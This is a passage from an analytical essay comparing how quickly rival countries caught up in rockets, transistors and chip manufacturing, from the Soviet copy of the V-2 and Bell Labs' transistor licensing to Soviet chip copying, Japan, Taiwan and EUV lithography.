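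The promise about staying in Germany did not last. The Soviet government had secretly decided in May 1946 to move the work east, and RussianSpaceWeb's *German A-4 team in Moscow* dates the decree on removing the factory equipment to 13 September. Early on 22 October, soldiers woke the chosen families and told them to pack. As many as 7,000 specialists and relatives left on 92 trains, according to Smithsonian magazine's *The Rest of the Rocket Scientists*. Most of the specialists came from other industries, mainly aircraft. The rocket contingent had about 150 specialists, or 500 people with their families. It was not much larger than the group of about 120 that von Braun had brought to Texas, and it was less experienced, since only a few of Gröttrup's colleagues had worked at Peenemünde.

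### From the V-2 to the R-2

In the autumn of 1947, a joint Soviet and German team launched 11 V-2s from Kapustin Yar, a new range near the Volga, and five reached their targets. The Americans had begun launching theirs in April 1946 and fired 64 from their New Mexico range by 1952. The Soviets had so few V-2s that they had to build their own.

The R-1, the Soviet copy of the V-2, first flew successfully on 10 October 1948. It looked almost identical to the original, but 35 research institutes and 18 factories had to learn how to make its alloys, cables, relays and welds. Of the nine missiles that flew properly that autumn, only one landed in the 16-by-8-kilometre target area. A year later 17 out of 20 did, though another account puts the number at nine. The army adopted the R-1 in November 1950.

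Sergei Korolev, the chief designer of long-range missiles, thought copying the V-2 was a waste of time. In January 1947 he asked to start work immediately on the R-2, which would fly 600 kilometres. Its warhead would separate in flight, so the body of the missile would not have to survive the fall back through the atmosphere. The government told him to finish the R-1, the V-2 copy, first. Stalin believed, as he had with the B-29, that factories learned fastest by copying.

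The R-2 tests gave Stalin's view some support. When Korolev's team tested the missile in late 1950, all 12 failed to meet their main objectives, even after the team had practised for two years on the simpler R-1. Harrison dates a successful R-2 test to May and June 1949, but that was probably the R-1A, a modified R-1 that the Soviets flew in May 1949 to try out the separating warhead.

### Gröttrup's group on the island

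At first the Soviet government treated the Germans well. Those with doctorates earned 6,000 roubles a month, as much as Korolev and more than twice as much as his deputy. The Germans were also useful. When a V-2 veered far off course at Kapustin Yar in October 1947, two of them helped find the fault in the guidance system. Others built a device that simulated missile trajectories.

Soviet officials gradually moved the German specialists to Gorodomlya, an island in a lake more than 200 kilometres north-west of Moscow. Most of them were there by June 1948, according to RussianSpaceWeb. They lived behind barbed wire and needed an escort to leave. Officials did not invite them to the R-1 launches that autumn or tell them about the R-2.

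Gröttrup's group meanwhile designed a rival to the R-2, the G-1. It had the same range at first and a separating warhead too, but it saved more weight by using the thin walls of both fuel tanks as the body of the missile, while the R-2 used only one tank this way. In December 1948 a council of Soviet engineers decided against building the G-1. Korolev had opposed it from the start. He had spent six years imprisoned under Stalin and come out to find that the Germans had built what he had only imagined. His deputy Vasily Mishin objected on more practical grounds that the R-2 could be produced soon with existing factories and test sites, which would need rebuilding for the G-1.

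The Germans went on designing missiles that nobody built. Gröttrup resigned as their leader at the end of 1950, and secret work on the island stopped around then. The first group went home in 1951, and most of the others, including Gröttrup, in November 1953. The Soviet rocket programme had therefore made serious use of them for about three years, half of that time in Germany.

### How much the Germans contributed

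Western newspapers tended to credit early Soviet successes to captured Germans, while Russian historians played down the Germans' role. Boris Chertok, who had recruited Gröttrup, wrote that the first Soviet ICBM had no German "birth marks". The historian Olaf Przybilski disagreed, pointing out that its tapering shape resembled designs from Gorodomlya. Smithsonian magazine concludes that the German group's ideas influenced Soviet designers and sped up their work, but does not estimate by how much.

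A resemblance in shape is weak evidence of copying. In 1948 and 1949 Gröttrup's group also designed a missile that would start with three engines and drop two of them in flight. The American Atlas later did the same, but its designers are not known to have taken the idea from Gorodomlya.

Of what the Soviet Union gained from Germany, Harrison ranks the knowledge that a missile like the V-2 was possible first, the captured rockets and documents second, and the German staff last. He argues that the Soviet Union already had capable rocket engineers, but that before the war they had worked on artillery rockets and rocket aircraft and had not considered a missile of that kind. His ranking is persuasive for the years after 1947, but it may undervalue what the German staff contributed in the 18 months before the deportation, when Soviet engineers worked every day beside people who had made V-2s.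 The Soviet engineers could have learned much of the Germans' tacit knowledge then, which would help explain why Korolev could do without the Germans so soon.

Captured German people and material together saved the Soviet Union roughly three and a half years on a missile the size of the V-2, if a Soviet team without them would have needed as long as von Braun's. Germany took six years from the first plans for the V-2, in 1936, to a successful flight. The Soviet Union took two years and five months from its decree of May 1946 to the first successful flight of the R-1. At the German pace, it would have finished in 1952. The captured people and material may have saved less time on the ICBM, because in the early 1950s neither country had yet decided to build one.

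In the United States, von Braun's group designed the Army's shorter-range missiles, the Redstone and the Jupiter. The Air Force gave Atlas to the aircraft company Convair, where Karel Bossart, a Belgian-born engineer, had been working on long-range missiles since 1946. Bossart designed steel tanks with walls so thin that they would crumple without gas pressure inside. Atlas still drew on German technology, because the company that made its engines had begun by taking apart and rebuilding V-2 engines.

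### The R-7 and Atlas

Both governments hesitated between ballistic missiles and winged ones. The Air Force cancelled Bossart's first project in 1947 and funded cruise missiles instead. Soviet researchers spent several years on a German plan for a bomber that would skip along the top of the atmosphere. Stalin reportedly sent an officer to kidnap the plan's author, Eugen Sänger, from France, but the officer defected to the West.

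The hydrogen bomb settled the argument, because it was powerful enough to make up for a missile's poor aim. Each country then built a rocket to suit the bomb it expected to have. In late 1953 Soviet officials asked for a missile that could carry a warhead of about five and a half tons, a figure based on Andrei Sakharov's forecast for a large single-stage bomb that his laboratory later scrapped. Korolev's R-7, built to meet this request, weighed about 280 tons at launch. It had four boosters strapped around a central core, and all five lit on the ground. Mikhail Tikhonravov, whose studies led to this layout, had doubted that engineers could soon build an engine that started reliably in a vacuum.

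The Americans expected hydrogen bombs to become much lighter, so in 1954 they cut the planned Atlas from five engines to three. The smaller rocket weighed about 120 tons. Harrison says the Soviet approach was quicker than the American one of making the bombs smaller. Both approaches caused long-term problems, as the Americans struggled for years to lift heavy loads into space and the Soviets fell behind in warhead design.

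The Soviet R-7 failed on its first launch in May 1957. On 21 August it flew about 6,000 kilometres to the Kamchatka peninsula, although the dummy warhead broke up on the way down. The American Atlas first flew successfully on 17 December 1957, over a deliberately short distance, and covered its full range on 28 November 1958. The United States was therefore about four months behind on a first successful flight and fifteen months behind on a flight of intercontinental length.

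The United States, however, was first to deploy its missile, putting a nuclear-armed Atlas on alert on 31 October 1959. The first R-7 base was not ready until around the end of that year. The R-7's size helped it reach space but made it a poor weapon. It took many hours to prepare and needed an enormous launch pad, so the Soviet Union deployed no more than a handful. The United States had more than 100 Atlases by the end of 1962.

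### Sputnik and Explorer

The Soviet Union put Sputnik into orbit on 4 October 1957, and the United States followed with Explorer 1 on 31 January 1958, 119 days later. The United States could probably have gone first. On 20 September 1956, von Braun's team launched a Jupiter-C, a Redstone with extra stages, to an altitude of nearly 1,100 kilometres. Its fourth stage was inert. A working one might have put a small satellite into orbit a year before Sputnik.

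The Pentagon had ordered the Army team not to try to launch a satellite. In August 1955 an advisory committee had chosen the Navy's Vanguard, a new rocket based on research rockets, for the job. The government preferred a launcher that looked scientific, did not take effort away from military missiles and would set a peaceful precedent for flying over other countries. It did not think coming second would matter much. After Sputnik it changed its mind, and on 8 November 1957 it gave the Army permission to prepare a launch. Vanguard exploded on its pad in December, and the Army put Explorer 1 in orbit 84 days after getting permission.

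The Soviet launch date also depended on a choice. Korolev had planned to begin with a laboratory weighing more than a ton, but it fell behind schedule. Worried that the Americans would beat him, he first launched a simple 84-kilogram sphere containing a radio transmitter. The laboratory reached orbit only in May 1958, as Sputnik 3. If he had waited for it, Explorer 1 would have been the first satellite by three and a half months.

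The four-month lag is therefore a poor measure of how far apart the two countries were in rocketry, and the payloads are a better one. Explorer 1 weighed 14 kilograms and Sputnik 3 weighed 1,327. The R-7 could lift that much because Korolev had designed it to carry a bulky bomb.

### China and Qian Xuesen

China's missile programme began with Qian Xuesen, whom the United States had trained and then expelled. Qian helped found the Jet Propulsion Laboratory in California and questioned von Braun for the US military in 1945. In 1950 the American government accused him of communist sympathies and withdrew his security clearance. It then kept him in the country for five years, partly so that his knowledge would go out of date, and let him leave in September 1955 while it was negotiating over American prisoners in China. A year later he was running China's new missile academy.

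Qian had not worked on Atlas and could not supply a design for an ICBM. From 1957 the Soviet Union sent China drawings, instructors and R-2 missiles, which were by then obsolete in Soviet service. It withdrew its experts in August 1960. China flew its own copy of the R-2 on 5 November, less than three months later, so it must already have had the essential knowledge when the experts left.

China took longer to develop rockets of its own design. The first, the DF-2 missile, crashed in March 1962, partly because its designers had lengthened the Soviet airframe without properly allowing for how it would flex. A corrected version flew in June 1964. China launched its first satellite in April 1970 and first tested an ICBM, the DF-5, in September 1971, in a partly successful flight of reduced range. It did not test the DF-5 over its full range until May 1980, when it fired one into the South Pacific.

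China flew an ICBM 14 years after the Soviet Union if the 1971 flight counts, and nearly 23 years after if only the 1980 flight does. It had also founded its missile programme about ten years later, so if the 1971 flight counts, it took only about four years longer than the Soviets to go from founding a programme to flying an ICBM. The period up to 1980 includes much of the Cultural Revolution, which disrupted the work.

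Qian and Gröttrup each brought foreign experience with large missiles to a country that had little of its own. China put Qian in charge, so he could train engineers, choose projects and argue for money. The Soviet Union kept Gröttrup away from its test ranges and its best engineers, but some of the Germans in its uranium programme had helped to set up a working factory.

### The rocket lags on three clocks

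| Follower and milestone | Test to test | Service to service | Effort time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union behind Germany, V-2 type missile | 6 years (October 1942 to October 1948) | 6 years 2 months (September 1944 to November 1950) | 2 years 5 months from the decree of May 1946 |
| United States behind the Soviet Union, ICBM at long range | 1 year 3 months (August 1957 to November 1958) | American lead of about 2 months (October 1959 to the end of 1959) | 3 years 10 months from the Atlas contract of January 1955 |
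| United States behind the Soviet Union, satellite | 4 months (October 1957 to January 1958) | not applicable | 84 days from the Army's go-ahead |
| China behind the Soviet Union, ICBM at full range | 22 years 9 months (August 1957 to May 1980) | about 21 years (end of 1959 to 1981) | about 15 years from 1965 |

The 84 days understate how long it takes to build a satellite launcher, because the Army's rocket had already flown. The American effort took two and a half years, counting from July 1955, when the United States announced that it would launch a satellite.

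## The transistor and Bell Labs' decision to license it

Bell Laboratories, the research arm of the American telephone company AT&T, sold the right to make transistors and taught buyers how to manufacture them. When Britain sold jet engines to the Soviet Union, by contrast, Soviet engineers had to work out for themselves how to make them. Bell gave its main course in April 1952, a little over four years after inventing the transistor. By then several other laboratories had built working transistors, but few firms could produce them in quantity.

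### What a transistor does

A transistor lets a small electrical signal control a larger current. It can amplify the signal, as in a hearing aid, or switch the larger current on and off, as in a computer. Vacuum tubes already did both jobs, but they were bulky and often burned out. In the late 1940s the US Navy estimated that tube problems kept 60 percent of its electrical equipment from working properly.

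The first transistor was a small slab of germanium with two metal points touching its surface and a third contact on the back. Germanium is a *semiconductor*, a material whose ability to carry current depends heavily on traces of impurities. One metal point injects positive charges, which travel just below the surface to the other point and make it easier for current to flow there. The two points have to be extremely close, typically less than a tenth of a millimetre apart.

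John Bardeen and Walter Brattain built the point-contact transistor at Bell Labs in December 1947, in a group led by William Shockley. Bell kept it secret for six months while preparing the patents and announced it on 30 June 1948.

### The French transistor

Herbert Mataré and Heinrich Welker, two German physicists working near Paris, built an almost identical device at nearly the same time. Mataré had developed crystal detectors for German radar at Telefunken, and this work became urgent after the bomber crash near Rotterdam. During the war he noticed that the voltage on one metal point sometimes affected the current through another. In 1946 he and Welker joined a French subsidiary of the American company Westinghouse. The subsidiary was setting up a germanium laboratory with money from the French telephone ministry. Riordan (2005), in *How Europe Missed The Transistor*, dates Mataré's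 first occasional amplification to early 1948 and consistent results to June, six months after Bell's.

Riordan concludes that the two men could not have copied Bell, because Bell had revealed nothing before the end of June. The June date seems to rest largely on Mataré's memory, and the company applied for a patent only on 13 August, after Bell's announcement. But Mataré's wartime experiments make independent invention credible.

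The French were also quick to manufacture it. By mid-1949 they were making thousands of "transistrons" for the telephone network, according to *1948*, the Computer History Museum's page on the European invention. Western Electric, AT&T's manufacturing arm, did not open the first commercial production line, in Allentown, Pennsylvania, until 1 October 1951, according to IEEE-USA InSight. Bell had struggled to make devices that behaved alike. In Paris, women on a small assembly line watched the points through microscopes, tested each one electrically and fixed it in place with epoxy once it worked correctly. France lost its advantage because the government put its hopes in nuclear power, support for the laboratory faded, and both inventors had returned to Germany by 1952.

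Soviet researchers reportedly made a laboratory transistor in about 1949. Vintage Technics' *First transistors USSR*, a collector's website, dates a set of experimental types to 1953 and the first series production to 1954.

### Why Bell shared it

The US government had sued AT&T in 1949, hoping to break it up as a monopoly. AT&T owned or controlled 98 percent of US long-distance telephone facilities, and its managers did not want to draw attention to that power by charging a lot for transistor licences. According to the American broadcaster PBS, Mervin Kelly, the president of Bell Labs, wanted to show that the company shared its inventions willingly.

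Kelly also thought that the transistor would improve fastest if other laboratories worked on it. Jack Morton, who led its development, hoped to learn from the licensees. Bell's engineers repeated this reasoning in internal memos, but they wrote those a decade later, after the policy had succeeded. Licensing did make commercial sense, because AT&T earned its money mainly from telephone service and stood to gain if other firms made transistors cheaper and more reliable.

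Bell showed the transistor to senior defence officials a week before the press conference. They could have objected, but they did not have it classified, and they immediately set aside money for development and production. The military wanted to protect the technology but also wanted several suppliers. At first the US government bought all the transistors Western Electric produced.

### The symposia of 1951 and 1952

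Bell held its first symposium in September 1951, for the armed forces and companies working on military equipment. In SMECC's *Attending the 1951 Symposium*, an engineer from Hughes Aircraft recalls receiving a 792-page book on transistors and their uses. Bell withheld the manufacturing methods, which it would share only with companies that took out a patent licence.

A licence cost $25,000, which Bell treated as an advance on royalties. The royalty was at first 5 percent of the selling price, so the fee covered a company's first $500,000 of sales. In 1953 Bell cut the rate to 2 percent. It charged no royalties on transistors for hearing aids, as a tribute to Alexander Graham Bell's work with the deaf.

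More than 100 people from the licensed companies came to the second symposium, in April 1952. EEJournal found figures ranging from 20 to 40 for the number of companies that sent them. Bell's history counts 26 American and 14 foreign licensees, which probably explains why some accounts give 26 and others 40. The companies attending included General Electric, RCA, IBM and the then little-known Texas Instruments, along with seven companies operating in Britain. Sony did not apply for a licence until 1953, although the Computer History Museum's *1952* lists it among the attendees.

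The visitors spent six days at Bell Labs and then went to see the Allentown factory. Bell's staff taught them how to grow germanium crystals and turn them into transistors, and answered their questions informally. Bell then published the course in two volumes called *Transistor Technology*, which engineers nicknamed "Mother Bell's Cookbook".

### What the teaching added

Morris (1994), in *The Growth and Decline of the Semiconductor Industry within the U.K. 1950-1985*, found that three British firms reproduced the point-contact transistor within six weeks of Bell's announcement, but none of the British producers he lists began manufacturing before 1952. Morris, a former semiconductor engineer, considers it far easier to make one working transistor than to produce large numbers that behave alike. Even in the United States, where four companies were in production by 1951, total output in 1952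 was only about 8,400 transistors a month.

Some of what Bell taught had not appeared in print. William Pfann of Bell Labs had invented *zone refining*, a way of purifying germanium, and the company had kept it secret for almost two years. A heater melts a narrow band of a germanium bar and moves slowly along it. As the metal behind the heater freezes again, most of the impurities stay in the liquid, which carries them towards the far end. For a bar that starts out uniform:

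impurity at the start of the bar after one pass = k × original impurity

Here k is the concentration of the impurity in the freezing solid divided by its concentration in the liquid. If k is 0.1, the first pass removes 90 percent of the impurity from the start of the bar, and later passes remove more. The workers then cut off the end where the impurity has collected.

Other lessons were harder to write down. Making transistors required physics, chemistry and metallurgy, but the only experienced engineers companies could hire came from the vacuum tube industry. Seeing a working factory gave these engineers some of the tacit knowledge they lacked.

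The French had made thousands of transistors without lessons from Bell, and RCA, General Electric and Raytheon had started small-scale production before Bell's 1952 course. Attending did not guarantee quick results either. Among the British participants, Standard Telephones and Cables started production in 1952, but Plessey did not start until 1957. The course probably saved most firms time, though the dates do not show how much.

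### Radios and silicon

Texas Instruments told its employees in March 1952 that it had bought a licence, according to Burgess (2011). That autumn it hired Gordon Teal, who had developed Bell's method of growing crystals. Texas Instruments' transistors went into the first American pocket transistor radio in late 1954. Intermetall, which Mataré founded in Düsseldorf in 1952, had already shown a radio with four transistors at a trade fair in 1953. But its owner sold the firm that year, and the new owners largely gave up research.

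Sony received its licence in 1954 and brought out its first transistor radio in 1955, about a year after the first American one. By 1957 Sony, still a small company, had introduced a pocket model for ordinary consumers that eventually sold more than 1.5 million units.

Teal's move mattered more for military equipment. Germanium transistors failed above about 70 to 80 degrees Celsius, so while still at Bell he had begun working on silicon, which tolerates more heat. Texas Instruments started selling silicon transistors in May 1954 and had no competition for three years. Ferranti, the first British company to sell them, started in 1958. It used diffusion, in which impurities soak into hot silicon through its surface. Bell had taught this method at a third symposium in January 1956.

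Britain was therefore about a year behind in producing point-contact transistors but four years behind in silicon ones. Morris puts the general British lag in silicon at only one or two years. He blames it partly on the small British market and a shortage of local suppliers of pure chemicals and specialised equipment, problems that a licence from Bell could not solve.

Bell remained a major inventor in semiconductors after it began sharing the transistor. Morris cites an estimate that Bell accounted for around 40 percent of the field's major innovations between 1952 and 1961. Over almost the same period, the number of American firms making transistors rose from 8 to 37.

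### Counting lags by country

Economists use the term *imitation lag* for the time between a product's first manufacture in one country and its first manufacture in another. It is a version of the service-to-service lag. John Tilton used imitation lags to compare countries in *International Diffusion of Technology* (1971), his Brookings Institution study of the semiconductor industry.

A weakness of the measure is that it ignores who owns the factory. In 1958, Ferranti began selling silicon transistors and Texas Instruments began production at a plant in Bedford. A table of national lags would give Britain the same date even if Ferranti had failed. This matters a great deal to a government asking whether its own firms have caught up, though hardly at all to someone who wants to know when British customers could buy locally made transistors. *Transnational Activity and Market Entry in the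 Semiconductor Industry*, a study of the British market, therefore examines American and British firms separately.

### What the patent studies found

Nagler, Schnitzer and Watzinger (2021), in *Fostering the Diffusion of General Purpose Technologies*, tried to measure how much Bell's policy encouraged other companies to invent. A new patent normally cites earlier ones that it builds on, so citations are a rough measure of follow-on invention. The three economists matched 72 of Bell's transistor patents with patents from other companies. The matched patents came from the same year and technical field, and had received the same number of citations before 1952. The estimate is:

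effect = change in citations to Bell's patents − change in citations to the matched patents

The extra citations from 1953 onwards were about 135 percent of the average for the matched patents. The study also broke down the increase by who made the citations. The groups in the table overlap, and the last column is derived from the study's estimates.

| Companies citing Bell's patents | Increase relative to the group's own baseline | Share of the total increase |
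|---|---|---|
| Attended a symposium | 612% | 33% |
| Did not attend | 99% | 67% |
| Held one of the first licences | 925% | 20% |
| Neither attended nor held one of the first licences | 112% | 60% |

Companies that attended increased their citations far more, but they were probably the ones most interested in transistors anyway. Most of the total increase came from companies that had not attended, so Nagler and colleagues infer that the patents and Bell's books were enough for many inventors. But a firm could cite Bell's patents without being able to make transistors, for example if it bought them and designed a new circuit around them.

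A fair comparison for an invention as important as the transistor is also hard to find, so Nagler and colleagues ran a second test comparing different groups of companies that cited the same Bell patents. Citations rose strongly outside telecommunications but not within it, where AT&T's dominance kept newcomers out. They rose much less at IBM, RCA and General Electric, which already had licensing agreements with Bell. Both results suggest that licensing caused much of the increase, since excitement about the transistor should have affected these groups too.

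The antitrust case ended in 1956 with a *consent decree*, a settlement that a court enforces. AT&T stayed intact but had to license all its existing patents free of charge. Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues (2017), in *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation*, used a similar matching method and found that the free licensing increased follow-on invention by 17 percent, mainly among young and small companies. In the published version (2020), they reported that the increase was lasting but occurred only outside telecommunications.

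Nagler and colleagues repeated the analysis without the transistor patents and got almost the same figure, about 17 percent across 3,556 patents. They attribute the much larger effect of the 1952 licences to the transistor's usefulness in so many industries. But those licences also came with lessons and manuals, so it is unclear how much of the difference came from the importance of the invention and how much from the teaching. Citations to the transistor patents did not rise further when the licences became free, which suggests that access mattered more than price.

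Neither study measures how many years licensing saved. Nagler and colleagues say they cannot tell whether licensing led to additional inventions or made the same ones happen sooner, which is the main question in estimating how long rivals took to catch up.

The results also provide little evidence about rival states. A licence removes the threat of a lawsuit, but that threat would not have stopped a Soviet factory from copying an American device. The Soviet Union could have gained more from Bell's teaching, but foreigners needed security clearance to attend the symposia. Soviet engineers may have read the manuals. Soviet production began two years after the 1952 course, but the timing alone does not show that the engineers learned from it.

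### The transistor lags on three clocks

| Follower and milestone | Test to test | Service to service | Effort time |
|---|---|---|---|
| France behind the United States, point-contact transistor | 6 months (December 1947 to June 1948) | French lead of about 2 years (mid-1949 to October 1951) | about 6 months from late 1947 |
| Britain behind the United States, point-contact transistor | about 8 months (December 1947 to August 1948) | about 1 year (1951 to 1952) | 6 weeks from Bell's announcement |
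| Soviet Union behind the United States, point-contact transistor | 1 to 2 years (December 1947 to about 1949) | about 3 years (1951 to 1954) | unknown |
| Britain behind the United States, silicon transistor | unknown | 4 years (1954 to 1958) | about 5 years from 1953 |
| Japan behind the United States, transistor radio | unknown | about 1 year (late 1954 to 1955) | 1 to 2 years from Sony's licence |

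The British effort time of six weeks covers only a laboratory copy. Counted to the start of production, it was about four years.

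## Chip manufacture after the transistor

British firms copied the first transistor in weeks but took years to start producing it. The gap between copying and producing grew when manufacturers began putting many transistors on a single piece of silicon, called an *integrated circuit* or chip. The Soviet Union copied American chips for decades and remained years behind. Japan and Taiwan started from American licences, and each came to lead part of the industry.

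### Why the factory is harder to copy than the chip

Most chips are made by the *planar* process, which the Californian company Fairchild developed around 1960. Engineers draw the chip as a set of flat patterns. The factory coats a disc of silicon with a light-sensitive film, shines light on it through a patterned mask, treats the exposed areas, and repeats this for the next layer. Printing the patterns with light is called *lithography*.

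A rival can open a finished chip, photograph each layer under a microscope and redraw the patterns. The photographs don't show how hot the furnaces were, how pure the chemicals were or how the factory lined up the layers. Small errors also multiply. If a fault at any step ruins the chip, and the steps fail independently:

yield = (chance that one step succeeds)^(number of steps)

CPU Shack's *Soviet's First Planar Integrated Circuits* (2025), an article on a collectors' website, reports that making one early chip took more than 300 operations. If each of 300 steps succeeds 99.9 percent of the time, 74 percent of the chips work, compared with 5 percent if each step succeeds 99 percent of the time. A factory with the higher success rate would therefore get about 15 times as many working chips as one with the lower rate, even if both followed the same drawings.

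Factories raise their yield partly by making more chips. The CIA's *Soviet Computer Technology* (1985) notes that American manufacturers told analysts they could quickly find which steps were causing rejects when they produced large volumes. A latecomer with low output therefore takes longer to find those steps.

Meanwhile the leader keeps improving. The number of transistors on a new chip has doubled about every two years, a trend known as Moore's law, so:

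leader's transistors per chip ÷ rival's = 2^(lag in years ÷ 2)

If the leading chipmaker doubles the number of transistors on a chip every two years, a rival six years behind makes chips with an eighth as many. The rival must also double its transistor count every two years just to stay six years behind.

### The first Soviet chips

Texas Instruments announced its SN51 series of chips in October 1961 and began mass production in 1962. Boris Malin, a Soviet semiconductor specialist, brought one of the chips home in his luggage after a year of study in Pennsylvania. In *Chip War* (2022), the historian Chris Miller describes how Alexander Shokin, the official in charge of Soviet microelectronics, looked at it through a microscope and gave Malin and his colleagues three months to copy it exactly.

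About 250 people worked on the Soviet copy of Texas Instruments' 1961 chip design, and CPU Shack dates their pilot line to 1962 to 1965. A factory at Fryazino, near Moscow, began preparing for production in 1967 but didn't really start until 1969, seven years after Texas Instruments. Soviet factories were making much more useful types of chip by 1970, but they kept producing copies of the 1961 design until 1991.

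Not all Soviet chip technology came from this specimen. Malin's institute had begun work on planar silicon devices in 1959 or 1960, according to Malashevich and Malashevich's *The Zelenograd Center of Microelectronics*. In Riga, Yuri Osokin put a germanium chip into production in 1962, the same year Texas Instruments began mass-producing the SN51. The Soviet Union was hardly behind in starting chip production, but the industry soon abandoned germanium for silicon.

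In August 1962 the Soviet government decided to build a centre for microelectronics at Zelenograd, a new town outside Moscow. The centre produced its first planar chip in 1965 and employed 12,800 people by 1971. Some accounts credit Zelenograd to Alfred Sarant and Joel Barr, two American engineers who had moved to the Soviet Union and impressed Nikita Khrushchev with a tiny radio. Malashevich and Malashevich disagree, and quote a Zelenograd director who rated the pair's technical influence as zero. Sarant had wanted to run the centre and lost his post as deputy director in 1964, so his former colleagues may not judge him fairly.

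### IBM's mainframes and Intel's 8080

Soviet planners also copied whole computers. They and their East European allies modelled their Ryad series on the IBM System/360, a family of large computers that IBM began delivering in the mid-1960s. They modelled later Ryad machines on its successor, the System/370. Copying saved them much of the cost of research and let them run IBM's software instead of writing their own.

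The CIA found that the Soviet models reached customers about seven to eight years after the IBM originals. When it also counted quantity, quality and value for money, it put the Soviets about four years further behind. One model, the ES-1060, was postponed from the first Ryad generation to the second, partly because its fast chips overheated.

The lag was shorter for microprocessors, which put a computer's central processor on a single chip. Intel introduced the 8080 in 1974, and the CIA dates the Soviet version, the K580, to 1978. The Soviets even kept "80A" in the part number. But they adapted American designs to what their factories could make, often spreading a processor over several simpler chips though a single chip would have been cheaper and more reliable.

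The Soviets also made very few microprocessors. Companies outside the communist countries shipped over 60 million in 1983, and the CIA suspected that Soviet output was 100 to 1,000 times smaller. The four-year lag in the first chip is therefore a poor guide to when an ordinary Soviet factory could get one.

### Stolen machines

From the early 1970s the Soviet Union also set out to get the machines that make chips. The fullest public account is the Office of the Secretary of Defense's *Soviet Acquisition of Militarily Significant Western Technology* (1985). It names no author, but the CIA probably wrote it. Robert Gates, then the agency's deputy director for intelligence, sent out a copy with a letter saying that the recipient might find the style familiar (*LETTER TO (SANITIZED) FROM ROBERT M. GATES*).

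Over about ten years, Soviet buyers acquired more than 2,500 major pieces of Western chip-making equipment, covering every stage from growing crystals to final testing. They used dummy firms, false export papers and professional smugglers. One smuggler, the West German trader Richard Mueller, tried in late 1983 to send the Soviets seven American VAX computers, which were useful for designing chips. Swedish and West German authorities seized much of the shipment.

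The Office of the Secretary of Defense credits the equipment with reducing the Western lead in microelectronics from 10–12 years in the mid-1970s to 4–6 years in 1985. The Office was arguing for tighter export controls, so it had reason to stress how much theft had achieved. But the CIA's separate study, which was secret at the time, also put the Soviets 4–6 years behind in microprocessors, and 3–5 years behind in memory chips.

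Both documents predicted that the gap would widen. To copy newer chips, Soviet engineers would have to trace hundreds of thousands of connections, work out how they fitted together and master more complex processing. Asia Times puts Russia seven to ten years behind by the late 1980s, which suggests the prediction was right, though the analysts may have measured different things.

Copying also sets a minimum lag:

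lag ≥ time to obtain the original + time to copy it + time to start production

Copiers can shorten each of these but can't start until the leader has something to copy. A country that copies every generation of a technology therefore stays behind even if its engineers are as good as the leader's. With chips, the last term was usually the largest.

Even buying a complete factory did not always enable a country to catch up. The Soviet Union bought one from Japan to make plated-wire memory, an older technology that stored data on magnetic wires. The Japanese firm handed it over in Yerevan in December 1976, the same year it stopped making such memory itself. The factory could in theory produce 120 million bits of memory a year, but in its first 18 months it made fewer than eight million, less than 5 percent of its capacity. The CIA blamed low-quality Soviet metals, not the Japanese equipment.

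### Copying, organisation and export controls

Malashevich and Malashevich, one of whom works for the Zelenograd chipmaker Angstrem, argue that Soviet engineers had to develop manufacturing processes themselves and did not merely copy. Western export controls cut them off from equipment, materials and measuring instruments, and the few samples that intelligence officers obtained were enough to study but not to run a factory on. Exact copies were impossible because Soviet materials and machines were different.

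Malashevich and Malashevich, who were Zelenograd insiders, put its lag at between zero and three years until 1980. They cite Angstrem's 4-kilobit memory chip, which came out in 1975, a year after Intel's, and its 64-kilobit chip, which came out in 1979, at almost the same time as Intel's. The CIA believed that the Soviets had 64-kilobit chips only in sample production by the early 1980s. Both could be right if the insiders were dating the first chips and the CIA the first deliveries. Both agree that the Soviet Union made too few chips. The insiders blame a shortage of factories, which forced Zelenograd's experimental plants to do routine production instead of developing new processes.

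The CIA blamed Soviet institutions more than export controls. Managers had production quotas to meet and little reason to risk a new process. Secrecy kept laboratories from learning what others had done, and design institutes sometimes produced computers that factories had to redesign before they could build them. Miller adds in a Big Think article that American chipmakers had a vast civilian market, which the Soviet Union lacked. The same article reports that the CIA arranged for many American chips reaching Zelenograd to be faulty.

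The lack of a market seems the most important of these causes, because it also explains the low volumes, which in turn explain the poor yields. Export controls made everything more expensive, but they can't explain why output was so low at a factory the Soviets had bought legally. The policy of copying probably did less harm in itself, since Japanese companies had also begun with American designs.

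### Japan and Taiwan

The Japanese electronics company NEC licensed Fairchild's planar process in the early 1960s, and other Japanese firms obtained it through NEC. They could also buy American machines openly and sell calculators and other consumer goods worldwide, so their factories had the production volume that Soviet ones lacked. Between 1976 and 1980, five Japanese companies and their government ran a joint research project on making denser chips.

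By the mid-1980s Japan had taken the lead in memory chips by making a known product more reliably, which a licence allows but does not guarantee. In 1980 Hewlett-Packard, a large American buyer, announced that Japanese memory chips failed far less often than American ones. In 1985 Intel stopped making dynamic memory chips, a business it had pioneered in 1970.

Taiwan started later and with fewer resources, when a government institute, ITRI, licensed a chip-making process from the American company RCA in 1976. The process was no longer among the most advanced, but RCA trained Taiwanese engineers in its own factories, much as Bell had taught its licensees. ITRI's pilot plant was making chips the following year.

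The Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), which grew out of ITRI in 1987, made chips that other companies had designed. It could fill its factories with orders from many customers, and so gain experience faster than most firms could by making their own products. By 2018 it had overtaken Intel in manufacturing. Taiwan took about a year to get a foreign process working and four decades to take the lead in chip manufacturing.

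Japan and Taiwan show that a country can start with somebody else's design and still catch up. Their success doesn't show that a licence is better than theft, because both also had American friendship, open markets and competing private firms.

### ASML and extreme ultraviolet light

The most advanced chips, including those that train AI models, now depend on a machine that only one company sells. The finest line a lithography machine can print in one exposure depends on the wavelength of its light:

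narrowest line ≈ 0.3 × wavelength ÷ numerical aperture

The *numerical aperture* measures how wide a cone of light the optics can focus. The best deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines use light with a wavelength of 193 nanometres and reach an aperture of 1.35 by putting water between the lens and the silicon, a method called *immersion*. They can print lines about 43 nanometres wide. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light has a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres, so machines using it can print lines about 12 nanometres wide even with an aperture of 0.33.

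Air and glass absorb this light, so the machine works in a vacuum and uses mirrors instead of lenses. To make the light, it fires a laser at molten tin 50,000 times a second, according to Reuters' *Inside China’s ‘Manhattan Project’ to rival Western chip power* (2025). The mirrors come from the German firm Zeiss and take months to make. A finished machine weighs 180 tons and costs about $250 million.

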